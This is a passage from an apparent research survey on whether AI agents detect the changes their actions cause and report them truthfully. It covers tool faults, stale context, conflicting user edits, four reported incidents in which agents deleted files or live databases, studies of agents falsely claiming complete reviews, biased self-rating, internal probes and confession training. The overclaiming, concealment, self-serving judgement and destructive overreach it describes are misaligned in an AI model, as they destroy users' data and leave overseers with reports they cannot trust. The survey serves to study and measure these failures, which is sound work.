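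Agents notice a failure much more often when the tool returns an error. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures (2026)* injected faults into the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. The agents treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials that had none, so in some of the 58.8% they may have reported a problem without detecting the fault. Telling the agents to check after each call didn't close the gap.

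Requiring agents to check their work may prevent more false reports of success than just making a check available. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents built solid objects in design software. In 22 of 156 single attempts, the agent announced that it had finished, but the object failed at least one test of whether it met the task's requirements. This happened 5 times when agents had to verify their work before declaring it done, and 14 times when they got the same feedback but followed an older rule for declaring it done. That difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

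Agents' final reports also contain errors like these. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports.

### When the action worked after all

A tool can also return an error for an action that succeeded. Suppose an agent tells a billing system to send an invoice. The system sends it, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees a timeout and tries again, so the customer receives two invoices. Reacting to the error causes the duplicate, because the agent doesn't know that its first attempt worked.

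*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures (2026)* proposes adding software between the agent and its tools. When the result of a tool call is uncertain, the software checks whether the intended outcome already exists and allows a retry only if it doesn't. This improved reliability without changing the model.

The remedy covers only intended outcomes. If the clean-up script deletes the spreadsheet along with the old drafts, a check that the drafts are gone will still pass. The check also doesn't establish who produced the outcome. If a colleague had already sent the invoice by hand, the software would correctly stop the agent from sending another, but the agent could wrongly conclude that its own first attempt had worked.

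### Changes that someone else made

An agent can't attribute a change to someone else unless it notices the change, and its view of a file is only as recent as its last reading. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026), an agent reads in a shop's settings that orders of 100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent relies on its old reading and answers that the customer must pay for shipping.

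They built 40 tasks of this kind from HotpotQA, a public set of questions whose answers depend on facts from several documents. They changed a fact in one of the files, let the agent read that file, and restored the original right after. The agent could reread the file at any time. The table shows how many of the 40 final answers agreed with the restored files.

| Help the agent received | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
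|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| An alert that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A tool showing the change, which it had to use before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Automatic updating of what it had read | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Failing without help is understandable, since nothing the agent had seen gave it a reason to check again. Some of the correct answers in the first row may come from memory, because the questions are public. The second row is more worrying because the agents had information that the file had changed and still gave the outdated answer in 9 to 17 of 40 cases.

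In *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user interferes more directly while the agent fixes a real software bug. When the agent reaches the relevant code, the user changes about seven lines in a way that conflicts with the fix and sends a message defending the change. Tan and colleagues found that users had changed the code themselves in 59% of recorded sessions with coding agents. Across nine models and 200 tasks, the conflicting edits lowered the share of bugs fixed by an average of 7.7 percentage points. The drop was 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4.8, 1.3 for GPT-5.5 and 16.5 for the weakest model. Helpful edits made almost no difference, so the drop comes from the conflict rather than the interruption.

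The user's message normally reveals who made the edit. In a smaller experiment with four models, the researchers also made the edits silently.

| Bugs fixed | Agent works alone | Silent edits | Edits with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.5% | 80.5% | 79.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 70.5% | 66.5% | 69.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 67.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 74.0% | 71.5% | 71.0% |

Each figure comes from a single run of the tasks, and only MiniMax's losses are clearly larger than chance variation. Knowing who made the edit didn't consistently help, perhaps because the messages also urged the agent to keep the edit.

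The silent edits come close to testing self-attribution, but the score only measures whether the agent fixed the bug. An agent could pass by repairing the user's lines while believing they were its own mistake, or fail because it recognised them as the user's and left them alone out of deference. In 63.3% of the failures that Tan and colleagues examined, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. The agents may have deferred to the user or not noticed the edits.

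Some other studies compare how agents judge themselves and others, but they don't concern changes in a shared environment. *XYEval (2026)* found that when users gave misleading advice, agents used phrases such as "I think" more than twice as often, and often presented the user's idea as their own. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans? (2026)*, agents worked in pairs and then rated how much of their joint success or failure was their own doing. They chose the midpoint of the scale in 74% of trials. These ratings could be fair or evasive, and there is no correct answer to compare them with.

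*Audit Without Verification (2026)* shows how easily one could mistake the effect of an agent's position for bias toward its own company in such a test. Agents belonging to several companies had to trace a defect to its source. With three companies, GPT agents found the source 13.4% of the time when it lay in their own company and 44.3% when it lay in another. For Claude agents, the figures were 42.5% and 59.6%. The apparent bias disappeared when the researchers compared agents in matching positions. Even with the company boundaries removed, accuracy ranged from 5.4% to 97.7% depending on where the researchers had injected the defect. An agent at the point of injection sees the defect in the material it receives, so it blames whoever sent it.

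### Seeing causes that are not there

An agent could also claim other people's changes as its own because it judges causes badly in general. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three models a written version of the task with the button and the light. The model plays a doctor or medical researcher and reads a list of 20 to 100 patients, which shows whether each patient took a treatment and whether they recovered. In every list, treated and untreated patients recover equally often, so ΔP is 0. The model then rates the treatment's effectiveness from 0 (no effect) to 100 (completely effective).

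Across 1,000 such lists, the median rating was 75.7 for GPT-4o mini, 50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini gave the correct answer of 0 in 20.5% of cases, Claude in 4.6% and GPT-4o mini never.

The models rated invented treatments slightly higher than real ones, such as paracetamol for fever, so any knowledge that the real ones work doesn't explain why ratings were above 0. A more serious problem is that Carro and colleagues included no treatments that worked according to the lists. A model that rates a useless treatment at 50 may rate an effective one at 95. It would then be misusing the scale but still telling the two apart. The models are also old, and they judged other people's treatments, whereas the people who pressed the button judged their own actions.

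No published test seems to measure directly whether a language-model agent can tell its own changes from those of others. Researchers could build one from existing parts. A second program would silently change some files while the agent works, and the agent would then say, for each changed file, whether it caused the change. Logs don't show when another program was reacting to the agent, so to get the right answers the researchers would also have to replay each run without the agent's action and see which changes still happened. They would also have to make sure that the agent's changes weren't larger or more recent than the others, since the agent could then guess correctly from size or timing alone.

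### How far a change reaches

One of those parts exists in *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test in which agents use more than 150 interdependent tools in simulated applications for chat, shopping, trading shares and similar tasks. The whole state is a nested list of entries, so a program can compare it before and after the run with the state it should have reached. If T entries should change, the agent changes M of them correctly, and it alters B entries that should have stayed the same, then

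completion rate = M / T and misbehaving rate = B / T.

An agent that makes three of four required changes and two unwanted ones has a completion rate of 0.75 and a misbehaving rate of 0.5. To pass, it must make every required change and no unwanted ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 55% of the 47 tasks, compared with 94% for people using the same tools. Li and colleagues attribute some of the failures to overconfident agents skipping essential checks of the environment.

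The misbehaving rate measures damage, though, and doesn't show whether the agent knows what it damaged. To test whether an agent knows the scope of its changes, researchers could ask it to list every entry it changed and compare that list with the program's. They could then test whether it knows which changes are reversible by having it predict which ones it can undo and then try to undo them.

### Training an agent to name its action

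Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENVRL*, apply inverse dynamics to language-model agents. Their method, EnvRL, adds two exercises to ordinary reinforcement learning, both built from the agent's own recent runs. In state prediction, the model receives a state s and an action a and has to predict the next state s′. In inverse dynamics, it receives the two states and has to name the action. The total loss is

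L = L_RL − λ₁ log p(s′ | s, a) − λ₂ log p(a | s, s′),

averaged over the recorded steps. L_RL is the usual loss for learning from rewards. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ start at 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the size of the model, and shrink towards zero during training.

The table shows success rates for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO, in the household simulator ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

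| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Rewards and state prediction | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| Rewards and inverse dynamics | 71.9% | 66.0% |
| Rewards and both exercises | 77.4% | 67.0% |

In WebShop, either naming actions or predicting states alone produces most of the gain, so the two exercises seem to teach much the same thing. In ALFWorld, neither exercise helped much alone, and the two together added 4.6 points, only slightly more than the variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that naming actions (inverse dynamics) helps less in ALFWorld because the observations already reveal the action. The gains persisted with a stronger training method and with a 7-billion-parameter model, where they ranged from 1.1 to 3.7 points.

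These gains are in completing tasks, and they don't show that the agents became better at saying what they had caused. Nobody else acts in ALFWorld or WebShop, so the correct answer in the exercise is always one of the agent's own actions. Because the training never includes a change the agent didn't cause, the agent might learn to name one of its own actions for every change it sees, which would matter in the shared folder. A natural extension would be to add steps in which another program changes something.

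### Four accidents

Such errors can destroy a user's files. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move his files into a new folder. According to his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent believed that it had worked. When the agent then moved the files, Windows treated the missing folder's name as a new file name, so each file took that name and overwrote the one before. The agent didn't notice this loss either. Listing the parent folder after the first command would have shown that the new folder didn't exist.

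In the same month, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. Replit's chief executive publicly acknowledged the deletion. According to Lemkin's posts, the agent told him the database couldn't be rolled back, but he tried anyway and it worked. Wrongly believing that a deletion is irreversible is less dangerous before the deletion than after it, when the mistake could lead someone to give up on recoverable data.

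The PocketOS accident of April 2026 was an error about scope. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reported that a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups. The agent apparently assumed that the deletion would affect only a test environment. The evidence for that assumption is the agent's own explanation, written afterward, and such explanations are a poor guide to what led to an action. The agent may have had no belief about the scope and simply not checked.

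According to a news report by SC Media UK, the agent that deleted 48,000 live files in September 2026 after mistaking Windows junctions for ordinary folders also misjudged how far its action would reach.

No outside investigator has published the full trajectory for any of the four cases. The owners of the lost data have reason to stress the agent's part in the loss, and the companies selling the agents have reason to stress the user's permissions and missing safeguards. The physical facts, such as a missing database or a rollback that worked, are easier to trust than any statement about what the agent believed.

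These cases can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many comparable tasks agents carried out in the same period, or how many similar accidents their owners didn't report. They are also a selection of the worst outcomes. If an agent wrongly believes it has created a folder and then happens to list the directory, it will correct itself and nobody will write about it. The public record therefore can't show whether such mistaken beliefs are rare and usually disastrous or common and usually harmless.

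## Whether agents report truthfully what they did

After the clean-up, the agent tells the colleague that it removed only the old drafts. The report is false, because the budget spreadsheet is gone too. Yang and colleagues examined coding agents' reports and found a false or unsupported claim in more than a third of them. Such claims can arise in at least four ways, and each needs a different remedy.

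### Four sources of a false report

- **Ignorance.** The agent had no evidence of the truth and no practical way to get it. For example, its script renamed a folder, and the sync program responded by deleting the spreadsheet an hour after the agent had finished.
- **Not checking.** The agent could easily have found out but didn't look. It never listed the folder after running the script.
- **Biased judgement.** The agent had the evidence but interpreted it in its own favour. It saw that the spreadsheet was missing and assumed, without any reason, that the colleague had moved it.
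- **Knowing misstatement.** The agent had worked out that its script deleted the spreadsheet and reported otherwise.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. One model trained for the paper provides an unusually clear example. When it translated a user's sentence into French, it noted in its reasoning that the user was female and chose feminine word endings. But when the user asked whether it believed they were male or female, it reasoned that it should deny knowing and answered that it had no information.

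Most cases are less clear, but three tests can narrow down the cause. The first is to have the agent list the folder's contents before it reports. The second is to show the trajectory to a new copy of the same model, presented as someone else's work. The third is to check the agent's internal state, private reasoning or other actions for signs of what it had concluded when it wrote the report.

| Source of the false report | Agent must list the folder first | New copy reads the trajectory | Agent's conclusion when it reported |
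|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Report still false | Misses the loss too | Nothing is missing |
| Not checking | Report becomes true | Points out that the agent never looked | Nothing is missing |
| Biased judgement | Report may stay false | Identifies the script as the likely cause | Someone else did it |
| Knowing misstatement | Report may stay false | Identifies the script as the likely cause | The script did it |

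Using the new copy doesn't show whether the agent's judgement was biased or it knowingly misstated what it did, because the copy would get the right answer in both cases. Telling these apart requires the last test, which is the hardest to carry out. The sources can also combine, as when an agent avoids checking because it expects bad news.

### Claiming to have read everything

Overclaiming is reporting more work done, or a better result, than the trajectory shows. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured it with five long but feasible reviewing tasks. In one, the agent has to examine 221 files of payment software and advise whether to release it. In every task, the agent has to write a one-page brief and explain how it scoped its review. All the files fit in each model's context window, so the window's size can't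 explain an incomplete review.

They ran 12 models, usually 20 times per task, and compared each report with its trajectory in three steps.

1. Software identifies the lines of text that occur in only one file.
2. It looks for these lines in everything that the agent's tools returned. A file counts as touched if even one of its lines appears, and files that the agent's helpers read count too.
3. If any file is untouched, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the report together with the list of untouched files. It decides whether the report admits the gap, leaves it unmentioned or claims a complete review.

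Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). The table shows what they then reported.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a complete review | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 219 of 300 | 106 (48.4%) | 99 (45.2%) | 14 (6.4%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 (59.0%) | 0 | 25 (41.0%) |
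| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 (73.6%) | 1 (1.9%) | 13 (24.5%) |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 (9.8%) | 54 (65.9%) | 20 (24.4%) |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 409 (52.8%) | 213 (27.5%) | 152 (19.6%) |

Smyth and colleagues also state that the GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their 219 incomplete runs. This figure combines 106 reports that made a false claim with 99 that didn't mention the gap. The models made false claims in only 35% of all 300 runs. Counting omissions as misleading is reasonable here, because the task asked the agent to describe the scope of its review, but the combined figure hides a difference between models. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest misleading rate of the 12 models, yet when its review was incomplete, it made an explicit false claim more often than GPT-5.6 did.

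The false claims also concealed failures. The researchers had planted defects in the files, such as a payment system that checks permission for only the first account in a batch. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file.

Ignorance is unlikely to explain false reports by agents that worked alone, because their own tool calls were in their context. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If they had just lost count of the files they had opened, false claims should have been most common when only a few files were left.

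The remaining explanations are that the agents didn't check, that their judgement was biased, or that they knowingly misstated what they did. The study can't distinguish these because the researchers deliberately didn't question the agents afterwards. The researchers suggest that training may have rewarded reports that looked complete. Graders may have been unable to tell finished work from work that only looked finished, or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported. In either case, an agent could learn to write "I reviewed every file" as the usual way to end a review, without working out whether it was true.

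The researchers also gave a model a single defective proof to approve, and the results fit this explanation. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, then approved the proof. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. The model seems to have described the proof it expected instead of the one in the file.

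Ignorance is a more plausible explanation when an agent delegates its reading to helpers and sees only their summaries. In a further experiment with six models, requiring delegation reduced explicit false claims from 34.5% to 16.3% of all runs, mainly because more reviews were complete. But among incomplete reviews, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Selection may explain some of this rise, since the reviews that were still incomplete probably had fewer gaps, which are easier to overlook.

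These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between companies.

### Judging one's own work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested for biased judgement by keeping an action the same and changing only its place in the conversation. In the baseline, the model judged an action in the user's turn of a new conversation. In the other two formats, the action was in the model's own turn, and the model judged it either in the same reply or in its next one. The ten models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it was in their own turn, though not for every combination of model and task.

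In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. Automated tests showed which patches worked. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals

P(good patch rated higher than bad patch) + ½ × P(both rated the same),

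for a good and a bad patch picked at random. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

When the model rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the reply after the patch and 0.89 in the same reply as the patch. Ignoring ties, the model rated the bad patch above the good one in 1 pair in 100 in a new conversation and 11 in 100 in the same reply. The AUROC fell mostly because the model rated bad patches higher in the same conversation than in a new one.

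Some individual ratings changed far more. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was in its own turn. In another setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code.

The model's average rating of the patch usually differed by no more than half a point out of 10 between questions that named the model itself as the author, named another model, or named no one. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

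The bias was usually strongest when the model had really written what it was judging. When models rated patches by another model, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in all formats, so a developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on stored examples could miss the problem entirely. But in some settings, an action's position in the conversation is enough to cause the bias. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the study, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after researchers had forced them to do it than when they judged the click in isolation.

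Biased judgement best explains these results. The model has the same action in its context in every format, so neither ignorance nor a failure to check explains them. The bias may arise because the model continues in the role of an author who has just handed in finished work, and such authors normally vouch for it. A knowing misstatement would produce the same ratings, but Khullar and colleagues consider deliberate scheming very unlikely in these models.

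The practical remedy is to move the action into a new conversation before asking for a judgement. The experiments involved short tasks and models up to GPT-5, so they don't show how large the bias is in current agents after hours of work.

### Reading the agent's internal state

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, looked for signs of false completion reports inside three small open models. They compare two yes-or-no judgements, each scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. One is whether the trajectory shows that the agent completed the task as requested, and the other is whether the report says or implies that it did. A report is unfaithful if

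completed < reported as completed.

The researchers rigged five kinds of task to fail, for instance by giving agents a broken file reader or asking for a document that doesn't exist, and added four kinds that agents could complete. Of the 3,210 usable runs, 940 ended in unfaithful reports, 839 in honest reports of failure and 1,431 in success.

Their probe uses the model's internal activity just before it writes each step. It joins the activity from the first step, a weighted average from the last two or three steps before the report, and the activity just before the report itself into one list of numbers, z. It then calculates

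risk = σ(w · z + b),

where the weights w and the constant b come from labelled runs, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe's AUROC for separating unfaithful runs from faithful ones was 0.91 to 0.93, depending on the model. The best language-model judges, which read the report and some or all of the trajectory, reached about 0.83 to 0.84. The estimated risk was often high well before the agent wrote its report.

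It is tempting to conclude that the agent knew it was about to make a false report. But all the unfaithful reports come from rigged tasks, while most of the faithful ones come from successful tasks. A probe that detected only whether a task was failing would rank every unfaithful run above every success and tie it with every honest failure. On the whole dataset, its AUROC would be

(1,431 + ½ × 839) / 2,270 = 0.82.

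If a probe could also recognise the five kinds of rigged task and rank them by how often each led to an unfaithful report, it would score 0.87. The actual probe scored higher, so it probably picked up something more, but its high score comes largely from how the dataset is built.

The probe also failed to carry over to some new tasks. When Xu and colleagues left web-search tasks out of its training, its AUROC on those tasks was at chance (0.50) for Qwen3-8B, one of the models. It rose to 0.84 after training on a few labelled examples. A general signal that a report will be false should have transferred without those examples.

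Even a perfect probe would show only that the agent's state predicts an unfaithful report. The state might encode that a tool failed and that the user wants a finished document, which could be enough to predict such a report even if the model never concludes that its report is false. A model also doesn't necessarily act on information that a probe can read, as Okcu and colleagues found in their grid experiment. It would be stronger evidence if editing the suspected belief inside the model changed the report accordingly.

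In Xu and colleagues' correction method, software interrupts the agent when the estimated risk exceeds 0.5 and tells it to compare its claims with its evidence. With a neutral prompt, this reduced unfaithful reports from 73.6% to 16.4% of runs for Qwen3-8B, and from 57.9% to 19.3% for Gemma3-12B. The interruption gives the agent a warning but no new facts about the task, so most of the false reports can't have come from ignorance. However, the researchers tried the correction only on rigged tasks, where admitting failure is always right. An agent that always reported failure would have scored perfectly, and the experiment doesn't measure how often the warning would make an agent deny work it had done.

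Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors can show that a model believes the opposite of what it says. They used 13 models trained to hide a belief. Three detectors based on internal activity or word probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on ordinary models that lied when told to, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. A judge that read the trained models' private reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

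Testing a lie detector is circular because researchers need cases in which they already know that the model believes something other than what it says, and establishing that is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### A confession after the accident

After an accident, users often ask the agent why it acted as it did, and it usually writes a fluent confession, as the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did. The confession is weak evidence of what the agent had concluded before it acted, because by the time it confesses, the transcript contains the command, the damage and the user's complaint. Any capable model could read these and write that it had acted on an unverified assumption.

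*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026) states the problem formally. In a simplified version, let R be the report, C the text that the model can read and H the internal state that the report is supposed to describe. One mechanism uses H to produce R, and another uses only C. The second can be constructed so that P(R | C) is identical for both, so no number of reports can show which mechanism produced them. To find out, one has to change H or C while keeping the other the same, and see which of them the reports follow.

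The paper tested this on three open models. It asked each model how it would answer if researchers had pushed its internal activity towards one emotion, such as joy, and showed it example answers produced under a different emotion, such as anger. All three models' reports moved towards the misleading examples. The shift was small, about 14% of the possible range in the most affected model. The models were also describing a hypothetical state, not one they had been in, so the result bears only indirectly on accidents.

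Models can also confess to things that aren't true of them. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model that researchers had not trained to have any hidden bad behaviour. When asked about its secret goals, the model gave a specific, sinister confession whose details largely followed the wording of the question. Similarly, if a user asks an agent why it ignored the warnings, the agent may explain why it ignored them even if it never noticed them.

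The absence of a confession proves little either. *AuditBench* (2026) gave models hidden behaviours, such as flattery, and found that further training made them admit to these behaviours less often.

An agent's confession to a deletion is stronger evidence if it matches reasoning the agent wrote beforehand, or if it contains a verifiable detail that is not in the transcript. Investigators could also give the transcript to a different model and ask it to explain the deletion as if it had been the agent. If the other model's confession is just as specific and convincing, the agent's own account adds little to the transcript.

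### Do models explain themselves better than outsiders can?

A model's account of itself would deserve more weight if it were regularly more accurate than an outsider's. *Strangers to Themselves* tested this by asking models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. In one, the model predicts how often it will abandon a correct answer in each of several school subjects when a user objects. The score is the correlation r between predicted and actual rates, where 1 means a perfect match in pattern and 0 means no relation.

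| Who or what makes the prediction, and from what information | Average r |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, from its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model, from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model about itself, from the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 |

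More information improved the predictions, but asking models about themselves did not make them more accurate. It did make them more flattering, as models predicted rates of harmful behaviour that were 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. An agent asked whether it tends to delete files it shouldn't may therefore describe how AI agents in general behave, but understate the faults.

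The evidence is more favourable when a model explains a single decision. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

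gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

To test whether this came from self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an outside model that had made the same decision. Using the model's own explanations instead of an outsider's increased the gain by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. This advantage is small, and an outsider's explanations provided most of the benefit. In the GPT-5 family, for example, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with an outsider's.

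Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

One study had models forecast how often they would give in to objections across many situations, while the other had them explain a decision about a single case they had just processed. The second task is closer to an agent explaining why it ran a script. But the decisions were about patients and employees described in a few lines, and neither study had a model report what its actions had changed in the world.

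Training may increase a model's advantage in explaining itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model trained to describe its own internal workings did so more accurately than other models trained to describe them, even when those models were more capable. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a model's behaviour changed during such training while the explanations it was trained on stayed the same. The explanations it gave ended up matching its new behaviour better than the training explanations did, which copying can't account for.

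### Training models to confess

Training can reward concealment if a single grade covers both the work and the report. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for apparent success and 0 otherwise, and misses 70% of false claims. An agent that has failed would then score 0.7 points on average by concealing the failure and 0 by admitting it.

Researchers at OpenAI published a method in 2025 that separates the reward for honesty from the reward for the task. As *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes it, the model first gives its main answer and then writes a separate confession, which is rewarded for honesty however well the task went. In the example, the agent keeps the 0.7 points for its answer whatever it confesses. If an accurate confession earns 1 point and a false one again fools the grader 70% of the time, the agent averages 0.7 + 1 = 1.7 points when it confesses accurately and 0.7 + 0.7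 = 1.4 when it conceals what it did. The trained models seldom misbehaved without confessing it.

A related method, self-report fine-tuning, trained models to admit factual mistakes in their answers to simple questions. The models then also admitted to hidden objectives, which the training hadn't covered. *Split Personality Training* trains a separate set of weights to report honestly and switches them on only for the report. Training them therefore can't make the model worse at its ordinary work, whereas OpenAI's method changes the same weights the model uses for that work.

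Users need a low rate of false confessions as well as a low rate of missed misbehaviour, since a model that confesses to everything misses nothing. Confessions may also be prone to self-attribution bias, because the model judges an action in its own earlier turn. Khullar and colleagues give confessions as an example of this format. Their results suggest comparing each confession with the judgement of a new copy of the model that reads the same trajectory.

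Rewarding admissions of failure has also not been enough to make final reports reliable. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI traced false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after this change, still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. The training may still have had some effect, since there is no comparison model without it. It may have taught the models to admit that a task is impossible, but not that they stopped halfway through a feasible one.

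Rewarding an agent for honest confession can only get it to report what it has concluded or can work out from its trajectory. The reward may reduce biased judgement and deliberate misstatement, and may encourage the agent to check the results before it reports. But if a sync program deletes a spreadsheet an hour after the agent has finished, an honest agent will still report that the file is safe.
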